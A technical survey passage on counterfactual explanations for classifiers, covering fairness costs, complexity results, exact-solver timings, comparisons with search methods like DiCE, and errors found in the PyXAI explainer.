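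They tried both tests on the Adult census records, using a causal graph from earlier work and equations fitted to the data. For 80 people with unfavourable predictions, the largest gap in cost was 33.3 between groups and 61.5 for an individual. That individual was an older woman from outside the US, whose lowest-cost option was to raise her working week from 25 hours to 92, at a cost of 67. If she had been a man from the US, she would have needed only a professional degree and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5. One extra hour a week appears to be given the same cost as one level of education, so the size of the gap means little. The difference in the recommendations is more informative, though it depends on the assumed graph.

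One remedy is to train the classifier only on features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. This equalises individual costs if the available actions and their costs are also the same for both groups. In simulations, it reduced accuracy from 86–91% to 58–67%. In the credit-card example, changing the classifier equalises costs completely only if the bank approves everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore also consider keeping the classifier and subsidising people with low incomes in the group with the wider spread, which brings them closer to the threshold.

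## How large a classifier can exact methods handle?

A solver can rule out many of a forest's regions at once, but nobody can predict how many will remain. Complexity theory gives worst-case limits, and timed experiments show how long solvers take on ordinary data.

### Easy and hard classifiers

In complexity theory, a problem counts as easy if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. One example is whether there is an approved case within distance k of an applicant, because checking a proposed case only requires running the classifier on it and measuring the distance. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time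 algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

A "no" answer to the same question is harder to check. If NP differs from coNP, as is commonly assumed, every NP-complete problem has some "no" cases without a short proof. An exact method must prove a "no" answer to show that no nearer counterfactual exists, so its proof can be extremely long even when the counterfactual is easy to verify.

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for finding one nearest counterfactual:

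| Classifier | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial |
| Single decision tree or decision diagram | Polynomial |
| k-nearest neighbours, continuous features | Polynomial under Euclidean distance, NP-complete under L1 |
| k-nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |

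A linear classifier with yes-or-no features is easy to handle because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. To change the decision by changing as few features as possible, we can start with the feature that helps most, then change the next best, and stop when the decision changes. Nearly all the results in the survey assume discrete features like these.

Plausibility constraints can make an easy problem hard. If a ReLU network determines which cases are plausible, the problem becomes NP-complete even for a linear classifier or a decision diagram, because the solver must also handle the network.

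Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard in general for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature never hurts, although the survey also lists them as polynomial. Suppose a lender has a list of pairs of documents and approves anyone who supplies at least one document from each pair. This rule is monotonic because extra documents never hurt, but finding the fewest documents that satisfy it is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The polynomial result seems to concern a minimal set of changes, from which no change can be dropped, rather than the smallest set.

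None of the surveyed work includes a causal model, a gap Artelt and colleagues call "alarming". If no feature affects any other, finding the smallest intervention is the same as finding the nearest counterfactual, so the causal problem is also NP-hard for forests and ReLU networks. It remains unclear which causal equations would make the causal problem NP-hard for a single tree.

### Why approximation is hard too

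When the nearest counterfactual is too hard to find, even a loose approximation may be too hard to guarantee. Artelt and colleagues prove this for the common penalised objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the squared error of the model's output to the weighted size of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and k-nearest neighbours, all with yes-or-no features.

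The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a counterfactual. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as

(not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃).

For each clause, we build a small tree that tests its three variables. The tree outputs 0 if the clause is true and c × M if it is false, where c is the number of clauses and M is a large number. The ensemble's output is the average of the trees' outputs, so it is 0 if every clause is true and at least M otherwise. We then ask for a counterfactual with output 0.

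Suppose the clauses can all be true together, and let D be the largest possible distance. With a weight of 1 on distance, the best objective is at most D, so an algorithm with a guaranteed factor K returns a case with an objective of at most K × D. If we choose M so that M² is larger than K × D, that case must have output 0, because any other output would add at least M² to the objective. The algorithm has therefore found an assignment that satisfies every clause. This works even when K is exponentially large, because M still has only polynomially many digits.

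The hard step in this proof is finding any input with output 0, and distance plays almost no part. A lender who has already approved someone has such an input on file. With d yes-or-no features, that input differs from the applicant's in at most d features, and the nearest counterfactual differs in at least one, so under L0 the recorded case is within a factor of d of the optimum. The exponential result therefore has little bearing on lenders with ordinary records.

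Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues on approximating the minimum distance. For a ReLU network with n neurons and L1 distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly the natural logarithm of n, again unless P = NP. For a thousand neurons, that factor is about 7.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that the field should aim less for the best counterfactual and more for a reasonably good one, and that it should study average cases. Worst-case results don't show how often hard cases occur, and the clauses used in worst-case proofs look nothing like loan data.

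### MACE in 2020

Karimi and colleagues published some of the earliest timings of an exact method across several kinds of classifier. These are the mean times per person for MACE under L1 distance with a tolerance of 0.001, on one 2.6 GHz processor:

| Classifier | COMPAS (7 inputs) | Credit (20 inputs) | Adult (51 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.3 seconds | 11 seconds | 4 seconds |
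| Decision tree | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Random forest | 11 seconds | 41 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Neural network | 3 minutes | 55 minutes | 9.5 hours |

COMPAS covers criminal defendants, Credit covers credit-card customers, and Adult is the census dataset used earlier. All three networks had two hidden layers of ten units, so the growth along the bottom row comes from the data and the number of inputs.

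Other settings took longer. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the slowest forest runs averaged 108 seconds, and the Adult network averaged 12.4 hours. Times also varied greatly from person to person, with a standard deviation of more than eight hours for the Adult network.

The paper's text gives runtimes of less than 5 seconds for logistic regression, 5 to 60 seconds for trees and forests, and at most three hours for networks, but for each group, some of the reported mean runtimes exceed the upper limit. Karimi and colleagues say that they put less emphasis on efficiency and used a general-purpose SMT solver, Z3, without adapting it to networks.

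The networks were small, but larger ones were no more accurate on Adult. The network with two layers of ten units classified 81.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 81.1% for a network with one layer of 100 units and 80.8% for one with two layers of 100 units.

### Bounds on hidden units

A solver may have to consider each ReLU unit both on and off, which gives up to about a million combinations for the 20 units in MACE's networks. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) reduces this number with a technique from neural network verification. The technique calculates the range of each unit's weighted sum, z. If z can't be positive, the output is always 0, and if z can't be negative, the output is always z. Either way, the solver no longer has to consider both cases for that unit. If 12 of the 20 units are fixed this way, at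 most 256 combinations remain.

Suppose a hidden unit computes

z = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2.

With income from 0 to 100 and debt from 0 to 50, z ranges from −12 to 8, so the unit may be on or off. The applicant with income 40 and debt 30 has z = −4. If we search only within a total scaled change of 0.2 from this applicant, income stays between 20 and 60 and debt between 20 and 40. Within these ranges, z is at most 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, at income 60 and debt 20, so the unit is off throughout the search region.

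This calculation, called interval arithmetic, overstates the range because it applies the full distance limit to both income and debt at once. Changing either feature by the full 0.2 can raise z by only 2, so the true maximum is −2. These overestimates build up in deeper layers, since each unit's range is calculated from the extreme values of the units before it, even when no single input could produce all those values together.

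Mohammadi and colleagues get tighter ranges from linear optimisation. They replace each ReLU with a region bounded by straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output must satisfy

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u × (z − l)/(u − l).

These conditions allow every true output and some false ones. With l = −4 and u = 4, for example, they allow outputs up to 2 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. But they leave no yes-or-no choices, so a solver can quickly find the largest and smallest z for each unit, one layer at a time. The resulting ranges are slightly too wide, but they always contain the true ranges, so it is safe to fix a unit based on them.

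Small search regions fix more units. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore start with a very short distance and double it until they find a counterfactual, then finish with a binary search. They tried three versions:

- MIP-SAT removes the fixed units from MACE's formula and leaves the rest to Z3.
- MIP-EXP encodes the network as a MILP and, at each distance, pushes the output toward the other class until the decision changes or the solver proves that it can't.
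- MIP-OBJ gives the distance to the MILP solver as the objective, so one run is enough, but it has to use ranges for the whole input space.

They tested the three versions on 500 people, using the same three datasets and network size as in 2020. All three were significantly faster than MACE, and the plotted times probably understate the difference, because they leave out every case where MACE or MIP-SAT ran out of time. The MILP versions also handled Euclidean distance on Adult and Credit, where MACE and MIP-SAT could not.

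MIP-OBJ was also faster than DiCE, the gradient-based search, on these networks and found nearer counterfactuals. As the networks grew wider and deeper, MACE soon reached its limit. The MILP versions scaled much better, but on Credit and Adult, DiCE's running time grew more slowly than theirs. In the larger networks, rounding errors in the MILP solver sometimes caused it to return no counterfactual or one that was too far away. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest running both MILP versions and comparing the answers.

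### Four kinds of solver on tree ensembles

The most thorough comparison for forests and boosted trees is from 2026, when Khouna and colleagues tested CPCF, their constraint-programming method, against OCEAN (MILP), MaxSAT and MACE. They used ten datasets with 5 to 57 features and three types of ensemble: hard-voting forests, soft-voting forests and XGBoost models. The standard ensemble had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5, so at most 3,200 leaves. They also varied the depth from 3 to 8 and the number of trees from 10 to 500. They ran 250 searches per dataset in each setting, with eight processor threads and a limit of 900 seconds per search.

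MaxSAT was the fastest on hard-voting forests but was far slower than the fastest method on soft-voting forests and XGBoost, where its formulas are much larger. CPCF was the fastest on those two and proved optimality for almost every standard query. MACE was much slower throughout and doesn't support XGBoost. It came first only once across 1,690 experimental settings, each judged by total time and by solver time alone.

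CPCF also handled deeper trees and larger soft-voting and XGBoost ensembles better than OCEAN. On hard-voting forests, MaxSAT was still faster over much of the range, but CPCF's time grew more slowly with the number of trees. These tests don't cover all the classifiers in use. For example, scikit-learn doesn't limit the depth of a forest's trees by default, so even a depth of 8 is modest.

CPCF's speed advantage over OCEAN depends partly on counting the time needed to build the optimisation model. Khouna and colleagues count both building and solving time, whereas earlier papers usually reported only solving time. Without the building time, the two methods were about equally fast on the standard soft-voting ensembles. A lender who builds the model once and reuses it for thousands of applicants would therefore gain less from switching to CPCF.

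OCEAN's disadvantage relative to CPCF was largest with squared distance, especially on datasets with many numerical features. Changing from L1 to squared distance makes OCEAN's problem quadratic, but it only changes the distances that CPCF stores for each interval of a feature.

### The price of plausibility

Khouna and colleagues then required every counterfactual to pass an isolation forest, the outlier test described earlier. It had 100 trees, so the solver had to handle twice as many trees as before. These are the median total times in seconds for standard soft-voting forests:

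| Dataset | CPCF | CPCF, plausible | OCEAN | OCEAN, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.6 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 27.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 | 38.0 |
| COMPAS | 2.0 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 48.4 |
| Credit Card | 3.1 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 39.9 |
| German Credit | 3.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 50.7 |
| Online News | 6.3 | 21.6 | 41.9 | 132.5 |
| Phishing | 2.1 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 28.0 |
| Seeds | 1.6 | 18.5 | 20.2 | 78.5 |
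| Spambase | 11.6 | 43.4 | 61.9 | 106.7 |
| Students | 1.4 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 25.8 |

The constraint made CPCF between 2 and 11 times slower, but the median time stayed below 45 seconds on every dataset. Without the constraint, 96% of CPCF's counterfactuals on Adult still passed the test, compared with 22% on Breast Cancer and 18% on Seeds.

Khouna and colleagues say that the constraint increases the advantage of constraint programming on larger or more structured datasets. CPCF's lead over OCEAN did grow in seconds, but it shrank as a ratio on eight of the ten datasets. On Seeds, CPCF went from being about 12 times as fast as OCEAN to about 4 times as fast.

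### Neural networks since 2019

In a November 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, conjunctive explanations for neural networks took a median of 0.08 seconds and at most 27.7 seconds. Yet Marques-Silva also wrote in 2026 that experiments on abductive explanations for neural networks had begun in 2019, "with no observable improvements since then".

The two statements are compatible because Marques-Silva was writing about complex networks, while the networks in the November paper had only 273 to 1,121 parameters. The new experiments don't show that the method can handle complex networks.

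MACE's network for Adult is in the same range, with about 640 parameters, yet MACE took hours per person. Part of the difference must come from the solver, since Ignatiev and colleagues used a MILP encoding and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They also asked easier questions, because their method never minimises a distance and each feature it holds fixed leaves the solver less to search. The speed of these explanations therefore doesn't show that nearest counterfactuals for the same networks could be found as quickly.

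In theory, guarantees can be harder to find than counterfactuals. For a ReLU network, Artelt and colleagues list finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision as complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be larger than NP. We can check a counterfactual by running the network once, but checking a guarantee requires considering every value of the free features. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by accepting a minimal set instead of the smallest.

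Small networks can be good enough for tables of a few dozen features. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, the network's test accuracy was higher than the XGBoost model's, or within five percentage points of it, on 19 of the 21 datasets. This doesn't extend to images or text, where a network can have more inputs than these models have parameters.

Exact methods are limited by the classifier's size and also need its hidden layers to have an exact linear form. *CONFEX* (2025) points out that the encoding can leave out a sigmoid or softmax in the last layer.

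### Network verifiers

Network verification is the most obvious place to look for methods that handle larger networks. A verifier typically tries to prove that no input close to a given one gets a different class. This rules out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. MACE's binary search has to answer the same question at each distance, so it could use a verifier in place of the SMT solver. In 2020, Karimi and colleagues already planned to borrow from this field.

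Success at verification may not carry over to counterfactuals, however. Adversarial examples involve very small changes, and within such a small region most hidden units stay either on or off. A refused applicant may need a large change in income, and the larger search region leaves more units undecided. Counterfactuals also need constraints that a plain robustness test lacks, such as allowing only one marital status at a time or forbidding a decrease in age. Mohammadi and colleagues say that methods for adversarial examples can't be applied directly for reasons like these, and they adapted the bounding technique.

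Marques-Silva sees a close link between robustness to adversarial examples and abductive explanations that hold only within some distance of a case. Mohammadi et al. and Ignatiev et al. used general-purpose solvers in their experiments, so their results don't show how large a network today's dedicated verifiers could handle when finding a nearest counterfactual.

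## How do proved counterfactuals compare with those found by search?

Exact methods and heuristic searches both return an altered case, but they promise different things about it. A counterfactual can come with up to five guarantees:

- validity: the classifier decides the returned case differently;
- completeness: the method finds a counterfactual whenever one exists;
- minimality: no nearer counterfactual exists under the stated distance;
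- region: the new decision holds for every case in a stated region, not only for the returned one;
- action: a person who carries out the recommended change gets the new decision.

A single query to the classifier is enough to check validity, but the completeness, minimality and region guarantees concern cases that the method did not return. The action guarantee also depends on how the person's other features change in response to the action, which can't be learned by querying the classifier.

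| Method | Access | Validity | Completeness | Minimality | Region | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded case | Training data, queries | Yes | If such a case is on record | No | No | No |
| Growing Spheres, DiCE, Wachter's method | Queries or gradients | Needs a check | No | No | No | No |
| Feature tweaking | Full model | Needs a check | No | No | No | No |
| LIRE (regions with recorded cases) | Full model, training data | Yes | If such a region is on record | No | No | No |
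| Nearest counterfactual by SMT, MaxSAT, MILP or CP | Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes (SMT: within a tolerance) | No | No |
| Conjunctive explanation | Full model | Yes | Yes | Only that no change is superfluous | Yes | No |
| Cheapest intervention by solver | Full model, causal equations | If the equations are true | If the equations are true | For the cost of the action | No | If the equations are true |

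The entries for solvers assume that the solver finishes. In a tree ensemble, every counterfactual also holds for all inputs whose features lie in the same intervals between thresholds, but it may not hold if any feature leaves its interval.

### The comparison of 2020

When Karimi and colleagues introduced MACE, they compared it with three other methods. None was a sampling or gradient search like DiCE, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Minimum Observable returns the nearest recorded case in the other class. Feature tweaking, a 2017 method by Tolomei and colleagues, finds changes that would lead to a leaf of the desired class in one tree at a time, so the forest as a whole may keep its original decision. Actionable recourse, by Ustun and colleagues, uses an integer program to find changes for linear classifiers.

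For each combination of classifier, dataset and distance, Karimi and colleagues took 500 people with an unfavourable prediction. A method's coverage is the share of these people for whom it returned a counterfactual with permissible values for every feature. The original feature tweaking method never returned one, so Karimi and colleagues modified it to move its candidates to permissible values before choosing the nearest.

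| Method | Classifier | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE and Minimum Observable | All tested | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature tweaking, modified | Decision tree | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Feature tweaking, modified | Random forest | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Actionable recourse, L1 | Logistic regression | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Actionable recourse, L-infinity | Logistic regression | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

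The figures for Adult are low partly because of how the two baselines handle categorical features. Half of Adult's twelve features are categorical, including occupation and relationship. Feature tweaking treats every feature as a real number, so Karimi and colleagues had to round its answers and pick categories afterward, which can change the classifier's decision back. The software for actionable recourse couldn't require exactly one category per feature, and it dropped the more complicated categorical columns. In Credit, all the categorical features are yes-or-no, and actionable recourse covered everyone.

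Feature tweaking's failures on single decision trees probably have a similar cause. Finding the nearest counterfactual for one tree is easy, so if the method fails for a quarter of people, the errors must arise when it converts the values.

Where another method did return a counterfactual, MACE's was nearer on average. These are the average reductions in L1 distance, with a tolerance of 0.00001 for MACE:

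| MACE compared with | Classifier | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded case | Random forest | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Nearest recorded case | Logistic regression | 93% | 82% | 6% |
| Nearest recorded case | Neural network | 93% | 96% | 3% |
| Feature tweaking, modified | Random forest | none to compare | 96% | 28% |
| Actionable recourse | Logistic regression | 5% | 42% | 10% |

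COMPAS has more than 5,000 people and only five features, most with few possible values. Almost everyone therefore has a near neighbour on record who received the other decision, and a solver can't find a counterfactual much closer than that. On Credit, the nearest counterfactuals for the forest were so close that the tolerance affected the results. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.001 shrank the reduction in distance relative to recorded cases from 97% to 61%.

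Actionable recourse also uses an optimiser, so a lack of proof can't fully explain why its answers were farther away. It may have minimised a different objective or allowed fewer feature values, and a proof of optimality holds only for the problem given to the solver.

### How often searches overshoot tenfold

Khouna and colleagues compare solvers for tree ensembles and write that heuristics regularly overshoot the optimum by factors of more than ten. They cite two papers for this, but only one of them reports averages that large.

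That paper is *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, which compares feature tweaking with the MILP method OCEAN. For 20 people per dataset, it divides the sum of feature tweaking's L1 distances by the sum of the optimal ones. With 100 trees of depth five, the results were:

| Dataset | Distance relative to optimum | Feature tweaking, seconds | OCEAN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
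| Credit Card | 10.2 | 29.4 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 4.5 | 22.7 | 0.5 |
| German Credit | 4.8 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| Online News | 31.7 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 1.4 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| Spambase | nothing found | – | 2.7 |
| Students | nothing found | – | 1.1 |

The overshoot was tenfold or more on three of the eight datasets. The supplement covers 88 combinations of dataset and forest size, varying both the number and depth of the trees. The overshoot was tenfold or more in at least 29 of them, and in another 20 feature tweaking found no counterfactuals at all. OCEAN was also faster on all six datasets where feature tweaking found any.

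A large ratio can still mean a small change if the optimal cost is low. In another experiment in the same paper, the optimal cost averaged 0.01 on Online News, 0.03 on Credit Card and 0.21 on Adult. If the distances here were similar, feature tweaking moved features by a total of about 0.3 of one feature's range on Online News and Credit Card, which a person might manage. On Adult, the total would be more than three times one feature's range, which few people could manage. MACE, with its tolerance of 0.001, also had a ratio of 7.6 in one setting with a small forest.

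Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, tested feature tweaking, DiCE and LIRE on five datasets, with 1,000 cases per forest. LIRE, by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, searches only regions with recorded cases. The table gives the average distance relative to the optimum for forests of 100 trees, excluding failed searches. The share of searches that failed is in brackets.

| Dataset | Feature tweaking | LIRE | DiCE |
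|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.6 (93.2%) | 2.3 (0%) | 2.8 (2.2%) |
| COMPAS | 1.0 (41.4%) | 1.1 (0%) | 1.0 (15.1%) |
| FICO (credit risk) | 1.0 (63.0%) | 1.3 (0%) | 1.3 (16.6%) |
| Pima Diabetes | 3.2 (79.3%) | 2.4 (0%) | 4.4 (1.0%) |
| Seeds | 1.9 (78.5%) | 3.4 (0%) | 4.8 (1.0%) |

DiCE and LIRE typically went one to five times as far as necessary. The highest average across the 50 settings tested was 5.8 times, for DiCE on Pima Diabetes with only five trees. Individual cases may have been worse, but an average tenfold overshoot is documented only for feature tweaking.

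The type of feature seems to explain much of the variation. In this version of COMPAS and FICO, every feature is categorical or yes-or-no, so it either changes or doesn't, and a search can't move it too far. Pima Diabetes and Seeds have only numerical features, and DiCE's ratios there were above four. But DiCE failed more often on the categorical datasets, in about one case in six, compared with one in a hundred on the numerical ones.

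### Exact answers in milliseconds

*Counterfactual Maps* also presents an exact method that can be faster than these searches. It converts the forest into non-overlapping boxes, each with a single class, and groups nearby boxes in an index. To explain a case, it looks for the nearest box of the desired class, skipping any group whose outer limits are farther away than the nearest box found so far. The closest point in the nearest box is a nearest counterfactual. For the loan tree, the index would hold just two approving boxes.

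Khouna and colleagues timed the generation of 1,000 counterfactuals on the forests in the table above. The new method took between 2 seconds and 10 minutes, including the time to build the index, and DiCE took between 14 and 33 minutes. Once the index was built, each counterfactual took between 1 and 45 milliseconds. OCEAN, which starts from scratch for every case, took between 10 minutes and 12 hours.

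DiCE is faster for explaining a single case, because it needs about two seconds per case, whereas building the index took more than nine minutes on Breast Cancer. The index for Pima Diabetes had 4.5 million nodes and used more than three gigabytes of memory. Khouna and colleagues say that extracting the boxes is the main obstacle to handling larger forests.

### The comparison on 3,755 predictions

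Ignatiev and colleagues compared their conjunctive explanations with DiCE, Growing Spheres and Wachter's method on the 21 datasets described earlier. Each search method had to return one counterfactual for each of the 3,755 cases, first for an XGBoost model and then for a small neural network. They used DiCE's random sampling, not its gradient search. DiCE and Wachter's method need a target class, so on datasets with several classes they ran both for every alternative class and kept the answer that changed the fewest features. They ran every answer through the classifier and counted only those that changed the decision and stayed within the observed ranges.

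| Classifier | Method | Verified answers | Features changed, mean (median) | Seconds, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Conjunctive explanation | 3,755 | 1.97 (1) | 2.10 (0.50) |
| XGBoost | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 (2) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 (3) | 5.52 (3.43) |
| XGBoost | Wachter's method | 3,461 | 20.59 (16) | 41.13 (23.99) |
| Neural network | Conjunctive explanation | 3,755 | 2.06 (1) | 0.31 (0.08) |
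| Neural network | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 (2) | 0.41 (0.20) |
| Neural network | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 (9) | 27.55 (11.33) |
| Neural network | Wachter's method | 3,357 | 20.12 (15) | 4.16 (2.59) |

DiCE changed almost as few features as the exact method. On XGBoost, it changed 2.3 on average, compared with 2.0 for the exact method, and took less than a quarter of the time. On the networks, the averages were almost equal, and the exact method was slightly faster.

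DiCE changed fewer features than the conjunctive explanation in about 13% of the XGBoost cases and 20% of the network cases. On the network for promoters, a dataset of DNA sequences, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the conjunctive explanation changed 6.1. On the XGBoost model for the divorce dataset, the conjunctive explanation changed fewer, with an average of 3.4 against DiCE's 5.6. Conjunctive explanations don't minimise L0, the number of features changed. A method that did would never change more features than DiCE, but this comparison doesn't include one.

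Wachter's method changed far more features, often nearly all of them, but it minimises scaled L1 distance, which doesn't penalise many tiny changes. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as a general ranking. They also set the software to aim for a probability of 1 for the new class, which may have pushed its answers farther than needed to change the decision. Wachter's method failed 294 times on XGBoost, and 191 of those failures were on a single dataset, threeOf9.

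Growing Spheres changed almost three times as many features on the networks as on XGBoost, probably because its second stage stops as soon as resetting one change brings back the old decision. In a tree ensemble, many small changes cross no threshold, so resetting them doesn't affect the decision. A network's score usually responds to every change, so the procedure stops early.

These figures count how many features changed, not how far each one moved, so DiCE's near-tie here doesn't contradict the ratios of up to 4.8 in *Counterfactual Maps*, which measure distance.

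### Adding a region to a searched counterfactual

A solver can extend a point found by search into a region by computing an abductive explanation for that point. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for every verified answer in the comparison. For the networks, they used their improved witnesses for the conjunctive explanations.

| Classifier | Source of the point | Features left free | Region is only the point | Region ignores a changed feature |
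|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Conjunctive explanation | 58.3% | 0.2% | never |
| XGBoost | DiCE | 57.3% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 51.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| XGBoost | Wachter's method | 56.4% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Neural network | Conjunctive explanation | 22.2% | 11.8% | never |
| Neural network | DiCE | 22.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Neural network | Growing Spheres | 8.6% | 37.8% | 6.1% |
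| Neural network | Wachter's method | 19.7% | 7.5% | 82.6% |

The regions for DiCE's points were about as large as those for the conjunctive explanations, and the whole procedure took about as long on XGBoost, averaging 1.8 seconds against 2.1. A search method can therefore find the counterfactual, but guaranteeing the region still requires a solver with full access to the model.

The last column shows how often the region leaves a changed feature free to take any value. Ignatiev and colleagues treat this as a drawback because the explanation then omits a change that the search recommended. But that change was unnecessary, since the feature can keep its original value without affecting the new decision. With DiCE, this happened in 22.6% of XGBoost cases, and in those cases the person could skip 43% of the recommended changes on average.

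### When a checked point is enough

A counterfactual found by search is enough for a loan applicant who wants one workable way to get approved, because a single query can verify that the changed application would pass. A smaller change may exist, but that matters little if the applicant finds this one acceptable. Search is also the only option when an outsider can query the classifier but not inspect its internals, or when the classifier is too large for a solver.

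An unnecessarily large change may discourage someone who could have managed the smallest one. A lender can limit this risk without computing the optimum. Suppose the lender uses search and tells the applicant with income 40 and debt 30 to raise income to 81, a total scaled change of 0.41. The lender can then use a solver to check whether any counterfactual lies within half that distance. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", since the nearest one is just over 0.3 away. This result proves that the suggested change is at most twice as large as necessary.

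### Contesting a refusal

An applicant who contests a refusal may need only one example. If the lender's classifier approves the same application when only the gender is changed, that single query shows that gender made the difference. The lender might respond that no change to any protected feature could have altered the decision. That claim covers every combination of those features' values, and when there are too many to submit, only a proof can support it.

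The same distinction applies to errors in a file. Suppose the applicant believes that the recorded debt of 30 is too high by up to 15, but can't give the right figure. The lender can fix income at 40, let debt range from 15 to 30, and ask the solver for an approved case. The result is "unsatisfiable", because this lender refuses anyone with an income of 40, so any such error made no difference to the decision. A search that found no approved case in that range would not settle the dispute.

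### Auditing a classifier

An auditor looks for patterns across many people, and errors in the counterfactuals can create a false pattern. In the census experiment of Karimi and colleagues, 20.4% of MACE's L1-nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age. When they used the nearest recorded case instead, the figure was 92%. Most of those age changes occurred only because the nearest approved person on record happened to be older or younger. An auditor who relied on the records would have greatly overstated how often age matters.

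Comparisons between groups have a similar weakness. Suppose the nearest counterfactual is on average 0.1 away in each of two groups, but a search overshoots by 10% in one group and 140% in the other. An auditor would measure average distances of 0.11 and 0.24 and might wrongly conclude that the classifier is unfair. Khouna and colleagues raise this concern about uneven errors. The overshoot figures above are for whole datasets, not groups, so they don't show how large the problem is in practice.

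Auditors may also want to know how fragile individual decisions are. *Counterfactual Maps* gives the example of a tissue sample with nine measurements, each scored from 1 to 10, which a forest classified as benign. Raising one score from 4 to 5 changed the classification to malignant. DiCE returned a counterfactual that changed two scores by a total of four points, and LIRE's changed four scores by a total of six. Both counterfactuals are valid, but a doctor who saw only those would think the benign result was less fragile than it was.

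### Claiming that no change would help

Proof is most clearly needed when someone claims that an applicant has no way to get approved. In the tests in *Counterfactual Maps*, the exact methods found a counterfactual for every case, so anyone who made that claim because a search had failed would have been wrong. With DiCE, this would have happened in about one case in six on FICO. In the comparison on 3,755 predictions, DiCE failed only once in 7,510 attempts, possibly because all the features were numerical. A user who doesn't know which situation applies can't tell whether a failed search means that no counterfactual exists.

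Claims that no change would help are more common under actionability constraints, as with the applicant who can't reduce debt or earn more than 75. The lender has the access needed to prove such a claim and the applicant usually doesn't, so it is reasonable to expect the lender to provide the proof. If the solver runs out of time, the lender can say only that it found no change that would help.

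## How can a proved counterfactual still turn out wrong?

A solver proves a statement about a formula, but a program decides the applicant's next application. The proof carries over only if the formula and the program agree, and only for as long as the lender keeps using that program. Coding errors and rounding can make the two disagree, and retraining replaces the program. (An action can also fail because the causal equations are wrong or because many people act on the same advice, as discussed earlier.)

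### Errors in a published explainer

PyXAI is a Python library that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. The paper *PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, says the library's explanations are faithful because it generates them from the model itself. Huang, Izza and colleagues tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025).

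*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* checked the PyXAI library's answers against the formal definitions. An abductive explanation is wrong outright if it doesn't guarantee the decision, and it isn't minimal if it includes a feature it doesn't need. The paper also checked contrastive explanations for unnecessary features. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* that few abductive explanations were wrong outright, but many explanations failed the minimality test. They accept that the first group contains real errors but mostly dispute the second.

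The errors they acknowledge came from ties. Votes can split equally in a forest with an even number of trees, and PyXAI applied the wrong rule when they did. Suppose a forest has four trees and the lender's program refuses on a tie, but the formula counts two votes as enough. A solver could then prove that a counterfactual with two votes is the nearest, and the program would refuse it. The developers have fixed the rule and expect ties to be rarer with more trees. That may be less true of nearest counterfactuals, because minimising the distance favours cases with just enough votes. With two classes and one vote per tree, an odd number of trees prevents ties.

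Another disagreement concerns the clauses that link thresholds on the same feature and so rule out impossible applicants. In one reported error, the explanation was to raise feature 1 above 6.5. The developers say that PyXAI should use the linking clauses, and that when it does, it correctly returns a rise in feature 7 above 0.411 instead.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. In the developers' example, a classifier returns "yes" if

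(age > 5 and age ≤ 30) or (age > 5 and not vaccinated).

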